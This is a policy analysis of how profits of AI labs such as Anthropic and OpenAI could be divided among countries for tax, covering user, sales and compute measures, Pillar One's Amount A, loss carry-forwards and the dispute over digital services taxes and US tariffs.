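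Anthropic and Microsoft measure AI use by country differently. Anthropic's September 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index report* divided a sample of conversations with its Claude models by country and found 21.6% in the United States and 7.2% in India. Israel used Claude about seven times as much as its working-age population would suggest, and India about a quarter as much. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, estimates the share of working-age people who use any company's AI products. The United Arab Emirates came first at 64%, and the United States was 24th at 28.3%. Microsoft based its estimates on data from devices that run its own software, adjusted for countries where other devices are common.

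A formula would have to choose between counting accounts, conversations and people, and the choice could shift billions of dollars between countries. Suppose the model company has 1 billion monthly users, 550 million in Populous and 450 million elsewhere. If 200 million of the users in Populous and 300 million of the others return every week, Populous has 55% of monthly users but 40% of weekly users. If countries divided the whole $20bn profit by users alone, switching from monthly to weekly users would cut Populous's share from $11bn to $8bn. Counting messages could lower it further if office workers in rich countries use the service all day.

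Free users are the hardest to place in a country because they leave no payment record. The lab has an email address, perhaps a phone number, and the internet address of the device. The number of accounts may also differ from the number of users, since one person may have several accounts or a whole classroom may share one. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a device appear to be in another country, and people have a strong reason to use one where a service is unavailable. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its products in China, so users there who get around the restriction with a VPN would count as residents of Singapore, Japan or wherever their VPN server is.

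Software agents also make it harder to tell which country a user is in. An accountant in Lagos may set an agent to work overnight on a rented server in Virginia, where it sends the model thousands of requests. The lab's logs would record these as coming from an American user. Other users never appear in the lab's records. About $3.8bn of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or 83%, came from customers who pay for the amount they use, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. If one of those customers is a bank that builds Claude into an app for five million people, Anthropic's records would list only the bank.

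Governments could check a company's count of local users against independent household surveys. A survey in Populous would show roughly how many people use the product there, but calculating Populous's share of all users would require comparable surveys in every country.

Governments and companies would also have reasons to distort the count. If $20bn of annual profit were divided among 1 billion users, each user would be worth $20 of taxable profit, or $5 of revenue at a 25% tax rate. A million fake accounts would bring a country $5m a year, and opening an account costs almost nothing. A company could lower its count in high-tax countries by closing dormant accounts there, or by letting people use the product without logging in.

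### Sales through other companies

Sales are recorded on invoices, and tax authorities already check some of them. For VAT on digital services, the European Union generally requires sellers to hold two consistent pieces of evidence of a consumer's location, such as a billing address, bank details or the country code of a phone's SIM card. A lab that sells a chatbot subscription directly to a consumer in Spain has probably had to establish that the customer is there.

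Business sales are harder to count by country. A third of Anthropic's 2025 sales were outside the United States and 47% went through Amazon and Google, according to a confidential draft of its stock market filing. Reuters obtained the draft, 龙 reports in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article on the Reuters report. The share sold through Amazon and Google, worth about $2.16bn in 2025, had risen from 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. In the first half of 2026, cloud companies' online marketplaces brought in 48% of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), which cites the public filing of October 2026. Total revenue for those six months was $16.286bn, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026), so about $7.8bn went through the marketplaces.

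When Anthropic sells through a cloud company, the cloud company bills the customer, collects the money, and passes it on after keeping a fee, which averaged about 16 cents on the dollar in 2025. At the end of that year customers owed Anthropic $909m, and the cloud companies were responsible for collecting 60% of it. Amazon or Google, rather than Anthropic, therefore often holds the bank details and tax invoices that would show where a customer is.

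The 47% overstates how much this hides. 金融界 reports that Anthropic signs contracts directly with these customers, sets the price and provides the service, so it counts the whole sale as its own revenue. Anthropic should therefore know who the customers are, though it may have to ask the cloud company for proof of where they pay from. The contract may still give only the address of the customer's head office.

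OpenAI's sales through Microsoft are harder to trace. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, a note from the analyst firm Futurum Group, explains that OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider of models sold through Microsoft's cloud. When a customer there spends $1, OpenAI counts only its own share of about 20 cents, while Anthropic would count the full dollar. Futurum Group considers both methods acceptable under American accounting rules. An auditor who looked only at OpenAI's books would see revenue from one American company, Microsoft, which would hold the customer list.

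How labs count cloud sales would greatly affect a sales formula. Suppose customers in Market buy $10bn of a lab's services directly and customers in Host buy another $10bn through a cloud company. If the lab counts all sales in full, each country has half. If it counts only a 20% share of the cloud sales, Market has $10bn and Host $2bn, so Host's part falls from 50% to about 17%. If that $2bn were then assigned to the country where the cloud company is resident, Host would get nothing. A formula would need every lab to use the same accounting method, which the sourcing rules alone would not ensure.

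Large customers can also distort the result. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Suppose one of them was an American software company with half its users abroad. Assigning its purchases to its users' countries would raise the foreign share of Anthropic's revenue from about 33% to 39%. Anthropic could make that adjustment only if the customer disclosed where its users were, and the customer might not want to share that with a supplier.

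A published split between home and foreign sales would not show how much a company sells in each country. American accounting rules let a company choose how to assign revenue to countries as long as it explains its method. It does not have to name a country whose sales are too small to matter to investors, though they might matter a great deal to that country. The missing information exists, and governments have ways to get it. Since 2023, EU countries have required many online platforms to report what their sellers earn, and a similar rule could make cloud marketplaces report the countries of a lab's customers.

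### Finding the computing power

Data centres are easy to find because they need building permits and large grid connections. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the power of the largest AI sites from permits, company announcements and satellite images of their cooling equipment.

World totals are much less certain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its database and China had 15%. But the database covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, and companies that publicise their projects are easier to include. Oxford researchers led by Zoe Hawkins and Vili Lehdonvirta looked at where the large cloud companies offer AI chips and counted 32 countries with such data centres, the New York Times reported in June 2025. Their count shows which countries have AI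 computing power to rent, but not how much.

Neither method shows whose work the machines are doing. The September draft of Anthropic's IPO filing listed commitments to spend at least $518bn on computing over the next decade, divided among six suppliers (Almazora 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Google, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for $252.5bn of this. By early November the minimum for those three had risen to $276.2bn (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts all the company's computing commitments at roughly $800bn. These sums are broken down by supplier, and the large suppliers have data centres in many countries. Anthropic also pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, according to Sean, so the commitments are a poor measure of what it uses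 in a given year.

The count also depends on the type of contract. Almazora lists about $161.2bn of equipment leases linked to the chip designer Broadcom. If Anthropic paid that evenly over ten years, the American states' rule, which values leased property at eight times its yearly rent, would count the leases as $129bn of property where the machines stood. The $252.5bn of cloud contracts might count as nothing, although they are worth more. Anthropic is moving from cloud services towards dedicated data centres and chips it leases directly, which would make its computing power easier to count by country.

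An auditor could trace much of the cloud use, because cloud bills usually show the region where the customer ran its work. But providers also offer automatic routing, which sends a request to whichever region has spare chips. Requests from France might go to Ireland at noon and Sweden at midnight. The provider's logs would record where each request went, but counting computing power by country would mean adding up billions of entries.

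Labs also train a model in one country and run it in others. Suppose a lab rents 100,000 chips in Home for a three-month training run and 50,000 identical chips in Host for a whole year to answer customers' requests. Home has two-thirds of the computing power when measured by chips rented during the year, but Host has two-thirds when measured by chip-months, because Host has 600,000 and Home has 300,000. If the model earns most of its profit the following year, when the lab no longer rents the chips in Home, a formula that used only that year's figures would leave out the computing power used for training.

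Chips also differ, so the choice of unit affects each country's share. Counting electricity favours countries with older, less efficient machines, and counting cost favours those that bought when prices were high. Counting chips gives a five-year-old processor the same weight as a new one. Performance, in calculations per second, is probably the fairest unit, but it would need regular updates and an agreed test.

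### Which factors an auditor could rely on

The table ranks the factors from easiest to hardest to verify. A factor that is easy to verify may still be easy to manipulate.

| Factor | Best evidence | How easy to verify | How easy to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres owned or leased directly | Leases, site visits, electricity meters | Easy | Fairly easy, by building elsewhere |
| Sales direct to customers | Invoices, payment records, VAT returns | Easy for consumers, harder for large firms | Hard |
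| Sales through cloud companies | Contracts and the cloud company's bills | Possible if the cloud company reports | Moderately hard, mainly through the choice of billing address |
| Computing power rented as a service | Bills and logs by region | Possible but laborious | Easy, by moving work between regions |
| Users | Account logs, household surveys | Hard, especially for free users | Easy, by redefining or faking accounts |
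| Training text | Licences, lists of web domains | Very hard | Easy, by changing what counts |

Sales are the best measure overall. A company can route a contract through another country, but somebody there has to pay, and the cloud company or the customer usually has a record to compare with the company's own. Data centres are easier to inspect, but a lab has more control over where they are.

Payroll, one of the traditional factors, would also rank high, because employers already report wages to tax authorities. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees in mid-2026, according to Rijo. It recorded $2.2bn of share-based pay in the first half of the year, an average of about $415,000 per employee, so countries would have to agree on whether to count it and how to value it.

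If governments still wanted to reward users or training text, they could agree on a stand-in, such as the number of internet users in each country or speakers of each language, and update it every few years. Auditors could check these figures without seeing a lab's records, and no lab could change them. But Populous would then receive the same share from a lab that trained on its people's writing as from one that used none of it.

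## How much profit there is to divide, and who would gain

Even if countries agreed on a formula and measured its factors well, they would need a profit to divide, and so far the best-known labs have had little. Anthropic's accounts give the clearest view, because the company had to publish them before it listed its shares in November 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports results for the first half and for the second and third quarters of 2026. Subtracting the second quarter from the first half gives the first quarter.

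| Anthropic, 2026 ($bn) | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −1.3 |

Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to two items. It spent $5bn on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and it recorded a $2bn non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, its operating profit would have been about $1.4bn, or 8.5% of revenue. If long-term contracts had also cut the $5bn computing bill by a third, the margin would have been about 18%.

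Other measures of profit differ widely for the same company. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had an operating loss of $0.7bn and a net loss of $80.7bn, but Mowshowitz calculates that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9bn. The net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When the company's value rises, the shares it will have to hand over are worth more, and the accounts record the increase as a loss. American tax law generally allows no deduction for this kind of loss. An international formula based on companies' published accounts would have to exclude it too, or Anthropic could carry forward a paper loss of about $100bn.

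OpenAI's operating losses are much larger. Its revenue rose from $6.7bn in the second quarter to $10bn in the third, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1bn to $10.9bn (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The adjusted figure leaves out some costs, including share-based pay, which came to $2.6bn in the third quarter, according to a Chinese report on the same documents (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*). With share-based pay included, OpenAI lost about $13.5bn. Anthropic earned roughly $2.5bn, or 15% of revenue, on an adjusted basis that also leaves out share-based pay.

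Neither company's margin is certain to improve. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600m off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI has been cutting prices too. If labs keep competing this way, much of the gain from AI will go to customers as lower prices, and no country will be able to tax it as a lab's profit.

### Whether the labs would come under Amount A

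Amount A applies to groups with revenue above €20bn and a pre-tax margin above 10%. Anthropic passed the revenue test in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI took in roughly $22bn over the same period and will pass it for the full year. Both companies fail the margin test. Anthropic would need a fourth-quarter operating profit of about $6.6bn on revenue of $20bn to finish 2026 with a 10% margin.

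Because neither lab has been in scope before, each also has to show a margin above 10% in two of the previous four years. If 2027 were the first such year, neither could enter before 2029. OpenAI could take longer, because its combined margin over five years must also exceed 10%. It lost $20.9bn from operations on $13.1bn of revenue in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Suppose it loses $40bn on $35bn in 2026 and then earns $20bn on $100bn every year. Its total profit over five years would still be slightly negative in 2029, and its five-year margin would be about 9% in 2030, so it would enter in 2031.

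How a lab counts its cloud sales could also determine whether Amount A applies to it. Suppose customers spend €25bn on a lab's models, cloud companies keep €4bn of that in fees, and the lab makes a profit of €2.4bn. If the lab reports the full €25bn as revenue, as Anthropic does, its margin is 9.6%, below the 10% threshold. If it reports only the €21bn it receives, which is closer to OpenAI's method, its margin is 11.4% and Amount A applies.

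### What past losses are worth

A lab that becomes profitable will not pay full tax straight away, because it can deduct earlier losses. In the United States, companies can carry forward losses made since 2018 indefinitely, but can use them to offset no more than 80% of a later year's taxable profit.

Suppose a lab has $60bn of past losses and starts to earn $20bn a year. At the American rate of 21%, it would normally owe $4.2bn a year. The losses would cut this to $0.84bn in each of the first three years and $1.68bn in the fourth, when they run out. Over the four years it would pay $4.2bn instead of $16.8bn. Britain and France let losses cancel only about half of a large profit, so the same losses would last six years there. India has no such yearly cap on ordinary business losses, but a company must use them within eight years.

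Tax losses can also be larger than the losses in a company's accounts. An American law passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the cost of domestic research and new equipment immediately. A lab that buys $10bn of chips might record a cost of $2bn a year for five years in its accounts, but deduct the full $10bn from taxable profit in the first year. Share-based pay can have a similar effect. If a lab grants an employee shares worth $100,000 and they are worth $1m when the employee receives them, the accounts show a cost of $100,000 but the company can normally deduct $1m. This deduction could be large for Anthropic, whose shares rose after it raised a record $81.3bn by going public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

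Under the present rules, most of these losses belong to the American parent. If countries switched to a worldwide formula, they would have to decide which countries should let the company deduct the losses. Suppose the model company had $60bn of old losses when countries began dividing its profit by sales alone. If only Home recognised them, Home's taxable profit would fall from $18bn to $8bn a year, and the old losses would cancel most of that $8bn for more than nine years. If countries also divided the losses by sales, Market would take on $27bn of them and, without a yearly limit on their use, would collect no profit tax for three years. At a 25% rate, Market would lose $6.75bn in tax. It could object that it never had a share of the research tax breaks or jobs that came with those losses.

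### The companies that profit from AI now

Part of the money the labs lose is income for their suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors note that close to half of OpenAI's $34bn of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. If Microsoft earned its overall margin on those payments, it made about $7.5bn in profit from OpenAI, which lost $20.9bn that year. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4bn, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. If its suppliers earned a 20% margin, they would make $179bn in profit even if Anthropic never made any.

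The table applies the Amount A formula to the two labs and to three of the largest suppliers, whose figures come from their published annual accounts. It leaves out the reduction for profit that market countries already tax.

| $bn | Revenue | Profit before tax | Margin | Amount A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, year to January 2025 | 130.5 | 84.0 | 64% | 17.7 |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 281.7 | 123.6 | 44% | 23.9 |
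| Alphabet, 2024 | 350.0 | 119.8 | 34% | 21.2 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13.1 | −20.9 (operating) | Negative | 0 |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | 33.2 | −1.3 (operating) | Negative | 0 |

Amount A would therefore have moved about $63bn of taxable profit from three companies that supply the AI industry and none from the two labs. These accounts are one to two years old, and Nvidia has grown a great deal since. It made an operating profit of $36bn in the quarter to October 2025.

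Some of the suppliers are outside the United States. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, had an operating margin of about 46% in 2024, and SK Hynix, the South Korean company that makes the memory used with them, had a margin of about 35%. Taiwan and South Korea already tax much of that profit as residence countries, so they have little reason to want a rule that would move it to the places where people use AI.

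Host countries could also have a stronger claim to the profits of the labs' suppliers than to those of the labs themselves. Under Amount A's sourcing rules, the sale of a component counts in the country where the final customer receives the finished product. A chip that goes into a server in Host should therefore count as a sale in Host, so Host could receive a share of Nvidia's profit even if the lab that rents the server made no profit.

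### Separating AI profit inside a larger group

About 88% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 came from data centres, so a tax authority could treat nearly all of its profit as AI-related without much error. AI profit is harder to separate out at Microsoft and Alphabet. In January 2025, for example, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to household Office subscriptions and raised the American price by $3 a month. A rule for AI revenue could count the $3, the whole subscription, or a share based on how often people use the assistant.

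Costs are even harder to assign. Alphabet publishes separate results for Google's services, its cloud business and its smaller ventures, but it records the cost of developing its general AI models outside all three. A hypothetical company might have a search business that makes a profit of $80bn on revenue of $200bn before model development costs, and a chatbot with $10bn of revenue and $6bn of running costs. It spends $20bn developing the model that both products use.

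| How the group assigns the $20bn | Chatbot's profit ($bn) | Search profit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| All to the chatbot | −16 | 80 |
| Half to each | −6 | 70 |
| In proportion to revenue | 3 | 61 |

The group makes $64bn in every case, but its "AI profit" ranges from a loss of $16bn to a gain of $3bn, depending on the method used. If a special rule taxed AI profit more heavily, the group would choose the method that shows the $16bn loss. It would also have to decide how much of the income from advertising beside AI-written search results to count as AI income.

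Investments make AI profit even harder to define. Amazon recorded a gain of $9.5bn on its stake in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, which is profit from AI but not from selling AI. A tax on the whole group's profit avoids these arguments, but it also covers search, office software and everything else. A tax on AI revenue avoids the question of costs, but governments would still have to decide how much of a bundled subscription counts as AI.

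Being part of a large group also affects when AI spending reduces tax. When Alphabet spends $20bn on a model, it can immediately deduct the cost from its profit on search. A stand-alone lab has to wait until it makes a profit of its own. The residence country therefore helps fund Alphabet's AI research from the start by collecting less tax, which strengthens its case for taxing the eventual return.

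### Estimates of who would gain

Several studies have estimated how much revenue countries would gain from new tax rules for multinationals in general. The OECD's *Update to the economic impact assessment of pillar one* (2023) used 2021 data to estimate that Amount A would move about $200bn of taxable profit to market countries each year. It also estimated that tax revenue worldwide would rise by $17bn to $32bn a year, because some of that profit would leave places that tax it lightly.

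In 2024 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that Amount A would have cut federal revenue by about $1.4bn in 2021, and by up to $4.4bn under other assumptions. The loss is small compared with the profit that American groups would contribute, because the United States is also a very large market and other countries would provide some of the relief from double taxation.

Two studies cover a single worldwide formula for dividing profits. In one, Delpeuch and colleagues at the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, averaged 2018 and 2019 data from the country-by-country reports that groups with revenue above €750m file. They assumed each country would use either sales alone or an equal mix of sales, employment and capital, whichever gave it more. About 30% of the world's taxing rights would move to a different country. The biggest winners would each gain close to 4%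 of the worldwide total, and the biggest losers would lose about as much. Because countries pick different formulas, their claims add up to more than the whole profit, so a common formula would probably move less than 30%.

Schultz and Cobham used the same kind of reports for 2016 to 2022. They gave equal weight to sales and number of employees and let countries keep the profit they already capture from oil, gas and minerals. They estimate that worldwide revenue would have been $300bn to more than $500bn higher each year. The table shows the average yearly change for the companies in their sample, not scaled up to cover all large multinationals. It leaves out 2020 because of the pandemic. The second formula, from the European Commission's old plan, also counts payroll and tangible assets.

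| Change in corporate tax from multinationals | Sales and employees | European Commission formula |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | +$4bn (+440%) | +$3bn (+369%) |
| Lower-middle-income countries | +$61bn (+216%) | +$29bn (+102%) |
| Upper-middle-income countries | +$112bn (+31%) | +$38bn (+10%) |
| High-income countries | +$140bn (+21%) | +$183bn (+27%) |
| Tax havens | −$41bn (−58%) | −$30bn (−43%) |

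Rich countries would gain the most money, but poor countries would have the largest percentage gains. The factors used to divide the profit matter as much as the principle of dividing it. If countries divided profit by payroll alone, lower-middle-income countries would lose $17bn a year and high-income countries would gain $290bn.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Much of the difference comes from how much profit each rule covers. Delpeuch and colleagues count 89 groups that would have met Amount A's size and profit tests in 2019. These groups made €809bn of profit, including €377bn above the 10% threshold. Amount A would move a quarter of the profit above that threshold, or about €94bn. All large multinationals made €5.2tn to €6tn of profit. The amount moved also depends on the year. The €94bn for 2019, about $105bn, is a little over half the OECD's estimate for 2021.

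The two formula studies cover similar companies but reach different conclusions about total tax revenue. Delpeuch and colleagues expect it to stay roughly the same, because a group could set losses in one country against profits in another. They cite an estimate that these offsets would shrink the tax base by about 10%. On their figure of €7tn for the profits of all multinationals, that is €700bn, which would cost governments €140bn a year at a 20% tax rate. Schultz and Cobham find that losses would reduce the gains by at most 12.5%, or $50bn on a gain of $400bn.

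They also choose tax rates that favour a large gain. They assume that each country charges its full statutory rate on the profit it receives, although many companies pay less because of deductions and incentives. When they use the average rate that companies actually pay, the worldwide gain falls to between $215bn and about $400bn. Under their most optimistic assumptions, it reaches $650bn to more than $1.1tn. Every income group except tax havens still gains at the average rate, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. All these figures assume that every country takes part.

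None of the four studies models AI companies separately, and OpenAI and Anthropic had far less revenue in the years they cover than they do now. The results for poor countries probably don't apply well to AI companies. Much of what Schultz and Cobham predict for these countries comes from counting employees, since multinationals employ many people in their factories, shops and call centres. An AI lab has few employees, so the division of its profits would depend mostly on sales, and poor countries buy little AI.

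### The model company under each rule

The table shows how much tax each country would collect from the model company under each rule. The figures are based on a 25% profit tax in every country and a company that makes $20bn in profit on $100bn of sales, with no past losses. Under the revenue tax, Home lets the company deduct what it pays to the other three countries.

| Tax collected ($bn) | Home | Market | Host | Populous | Total |
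|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 4.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Amount A | 4.13 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 5.00 |
| Amount A's profit, divided by users, text and data centres | 4.13 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 5.00 |
| Whole profit by users, text and data centres | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| Whole profit by sales, payroll and data centres | 2.92 | 1.17 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 5.00 |
| Whole profit by sales and payroll | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.00 |
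| Whole profit by sales alone | 2.00 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Present rules plus a 3% revenue tax outside Home | 4.05 | 1.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 6.35 |

Home does worse under every alternative, but it loses only about 8% of its revenue under Amount A and 10% under the revenue tax, compared with a third or more under any formula that divides the whole profit. Market does best when only sales count, and second best under the revenue tax. Host gains most when data centres count. Populous does best when users and training text count, but all of that gain comes from the factors that are hardest to check. Among the rules an auditor could apply with some confidence, Populous would choose sales alone, then the revenue tax.

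The ranking changes with the company's profit. The next table keeps sales at $100bn and shows what Market and Populous would collect in a year with a profit of zero, $20bn or $60bn. The last is a 60% margin, close to Nvidia's.

| Tax collected by Market and by Populous ($bn) | No profit | $20bn profit | $60bn profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 0.30 and 0 | 0.30 and 0 | 0.30 and 0 |
| Amount A | 0.30 and 0 | 0.58 and 0.06 | 1.71 and 0.31 |
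| Sales alone | 0 and 0 | 2.25 and 0.50 | 6.75 and 1.50 |
| Present rules plus a 3% revenue tax | 1.65 and 0.30 | 1.65 and 0.30 | 1.65 and 0.30 |

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68bn a year. If a third of that came from outside the United States, as in 2025, and every other country taxed its share of the revenue at 3%, they would collect about $680m in total. A profit tax would raise nothing from those sales, because the company made an operating loss.

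If its taxable profit were instead 15% of revenue, in line with its adjusted margin, a sales-only formula would raise about $850m for those countries at a 25% rate, and Amount A would raise about $70m. Even the larger sum is less than France alone expected to collect from its digital services tax in 2025.

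## Whether a country can tax over United States objection

Most of the companies that would owe these taxes are American. A country that taxes them against Washington's wishes may violate its tax treaty with the United States, and its exporters may face American tariffs. The OECD's Pillar One plan was supposed to remove both risks. Market countries would have been allowed to tax a share of the largest companies' profit, called Amount A, and would have given up their digital services taxes (DSTs) in return.

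### Why Pillar One stalled

The Amount A treaty could not take effect without the United States. At least 30 countries had to ratify it, and together they had to host at least 60% of the parent companies in scope. The draft measured this share in points, which it assigned to each country by the number of those companies it hosted. The treaty needed 600 of the 999 points. The United States had 486, which left 513 for all other countries combined.

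The rule protected the countries that joined, because without the United States they would have given up their digital services taxes for a tax that reached few of the companies they wanted to charge.

American ratification required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Many in Congress did not want to give tax revenue to other countries. Rebecca Burch, the Treasury official, later said Amount A "was never going to pass in the United States", according to Alvarez & Marsal. Other governments were reluctant to finish a deal that the United States might never join.

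Negotiators also disagreed about Amount B, the other part of Pillar One. Amount B would set a standard profit for subsidiaries that buy goods from their group and resell them locally, mostly between 1.5% and 5.5% of sales. If a distributor sells $1bn of goods a year and the standard margin is 3%, Amount B would fix its profit at $30m, even if a local auditor thinks the right figure is 6%, or $60m. The United States wanted the standard to be mandatory for every country, which would have protected its companies from such audits. The OECD's version of February 2024 let each country choose whether to apply it, and India objected to parts of it. The disagreement was still unresolved when countries missed their June 2024 deadline for signing the Amount A treaty. Janet Yellen, then the US Treasury Secretary, had blamed India and China for the delay.

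Amount B covers physical goods but not services or software, so it would not have changed the margin of a lab's foreign sales office. The dispute over Amount B therefore had little to do with AI, but it helped block the only negotiated rule that would have moved AI profit to market countries.

In January 2025 the officials who chaired the talks were still reporting progress towards a final package in the OECD's *Pillar One update* (2025). A week later President Trump took office and declared that the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States unless Congress acted.

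### From the French tax to the 2021 truce

France passed its digital services tax (DST) in July 2019. The US Trade Representative investigated it under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against countries whose practices the government finds unreasonable or discriminatory. In December 2019 the Trade Representative found that the tax discriminated against American companies and proposed tariffs of up to 100% on about $2.4bn of French goods, including champagne and cheese. The final list, in July 2020, set a 25% tariff on $1.3bn of goods such as cosmetics and handbags. The Trade Representative suspended that tariff before importers had paid any of it.

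In June 2020 the Trade Representative opened investigations into ten more taxes or proposals, and then found against those of Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey. A year later the United States announced 25% tariffs on about $2.1bn of goods from the six countries and suspended them at once. The tariffs would have raised roughly $525m a year, because American officials had tried to match what the DSTs took from American companies.

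The truce came in October 2021, just after the countries negotiating Pillar One agreed on its outline. Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain could keep their taxes until Amount A began, and the United States dropped its tariffs. Turkey and India soon made similar agreements. If a company paid more DST during the truce than it would have under Amount A, the countries promised to credit the excess against its later Amount A tax.

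That promise could have been expensive. If the model company had owed Market a 3% tax on its sales for the two years the truce was first meant to last, Market would have collected $2.7bn. Amount A, at a 25% tax rate, would have raised about $560m over the same two years, so the company would have had a credit of roughly $2.1bn, more than seven years of Amount A tax. But Pillar One never began, and the European countries kept all the money. The truce expired in June 2024.

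### Canada gives way

Canada had not joined the truce. It passed a 3% DST in 2024 that applied retroactively to revenue from 2022 onward, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. Its parliamentary budget office expected the tax to raise C$7.2bn over five years. On 27 June Trump ended trade talks with Canada because of the tax. On 29 June, the day before the first payments were due, the government announced that it would repeal the tax, and talks resumed.

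Canada gained little from repealing its digital services tax. On 1 August the United States raised its tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%. The repeal removed one American complaint but left the others, so a government that gives up revenue in the hope of lower tariffs may lose the revenue without getting the lower tariffs.

### The 100% threat

On 26 June 2026 Trump wrote that any country imposing a digital services tax (DST) on American companies would immediately face a 100% tariff on all the goods it sends to the United States. The tariff would override existing trade deals, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). The threat came a day after EU countries met Trump's deadline for cutting their own tariffs, according to The News International's *Trump threatens 100% Tariff on nations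 imposing digital services taxes* (2026).

It is unclear whether Trump's tariff threat covers countries that already have a digital services tax. He complained about European countries that were "close to actually doing this" and said the tariff would follow "if they proceed", which suggests that he was targeting new taxes. But roughly half of the OECD's European members had already proposed, announced or introduced a digital services tax, according to a Tax Foundation count reported in CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* (2026).

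Trump also has less power to act immediately than he had against Canada. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency powers law. Section 301 normally requires an investigation and a public comment period, which take months. Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 allows tariffs of up to 50% on countries that discriminate against American commerce, but no president has used it to impose one. Officials might try to reuse their 2019 to 2021 findings against the older taxes, but they have no findings against a new tax on AI.

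The United States imposed Section 301 tariffs four weeks after the threat, but not over digital taxes. From 24 July it charged 10% to 12.5% on goods from 60 economies that it said do too little to keep out products of forced labour, according to China Daily's *US to impose new tariffs under Section 301 investigations* (2026). Britain, which has a DST, and Canada, which had dropped its tax, were both charged the 10% rate. A separate investigation, still open in July, looked at whether 16 countries produce too much.

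European governments have not retreated since the threat. António Costa proposed an EU levy almost five months later, though any member state can veto it, because the EU needs unanimity for new taxes and new sources of budget revenue.

### Whether DSTs single out American companies

The United States objects mainly because most of the companies large enough to owe a digital services tax (DST) are American. In the first year of Britain's tax, five groups paid about 90% of it. French politicians called their version the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, which makes it hard to argue that the effect was accidental. In August 2025 Trump called digital taxes and regulations measures "designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology", words that the South China Morning Post (2026) quotes in *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax*.

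Governments with DSTs reply that the taxes apply regardless of nationality. A Chinese marketplace or a French advertising company above the threshold owes the same rate as Google. A high threshold also serves to spare small firms the cost of filing. And the US state of Maryland introduced its own tax on large companies' digital advertising revenue in 2022, at rates of up to 10%.

Both sides have a point, because they mean different things by discrimination. The laws are neutral in form, but governments chose the taxed businesses and the thresholds knowing who would pay. A tax on AI subscriptions alone would be harder to defend than the existing DSTs, because the companies with large AI sales outside China are nearly all American and a €750m threshold would probably exempt most European developers. A tax on all software and services bought from abroad would answer the objection much better,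 since it would also reach Indian outsourcing firms and German software companies. But it would give many more governments a reason to object, because they would have exporters to protect.

### The OECD talks

The OECD's wider negotiating forum, the Inclusive Framework, has more than 140 members and has returned to the subject without reviving the old treaty. In March 2026 Burch said that Pillar One was not the basis for new talks and that the United States was prepared to act against countries with DSTs, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). Benjamin Angel, the European Commission's head of direct tax, had predicted in January that any new plan would look different, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EU Sees Reopened OECD Digital Tax Talks Departing From Old Plan* (2026).

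In May the finance ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich countries that includes the United States, asked the OECD for a progress report by the end of 2026. Under their communiqué, which the tax news service Regfollower (2026) reproduces, the report should identify "a shared understanding of any challenges" that the digital economy poses to the present tax system. The word "any" lets the United States sign without conceding that the present rules have failed. The communiqué's paragraphs on the subject do not mention AI, which Burch wants to keep out of the talks.

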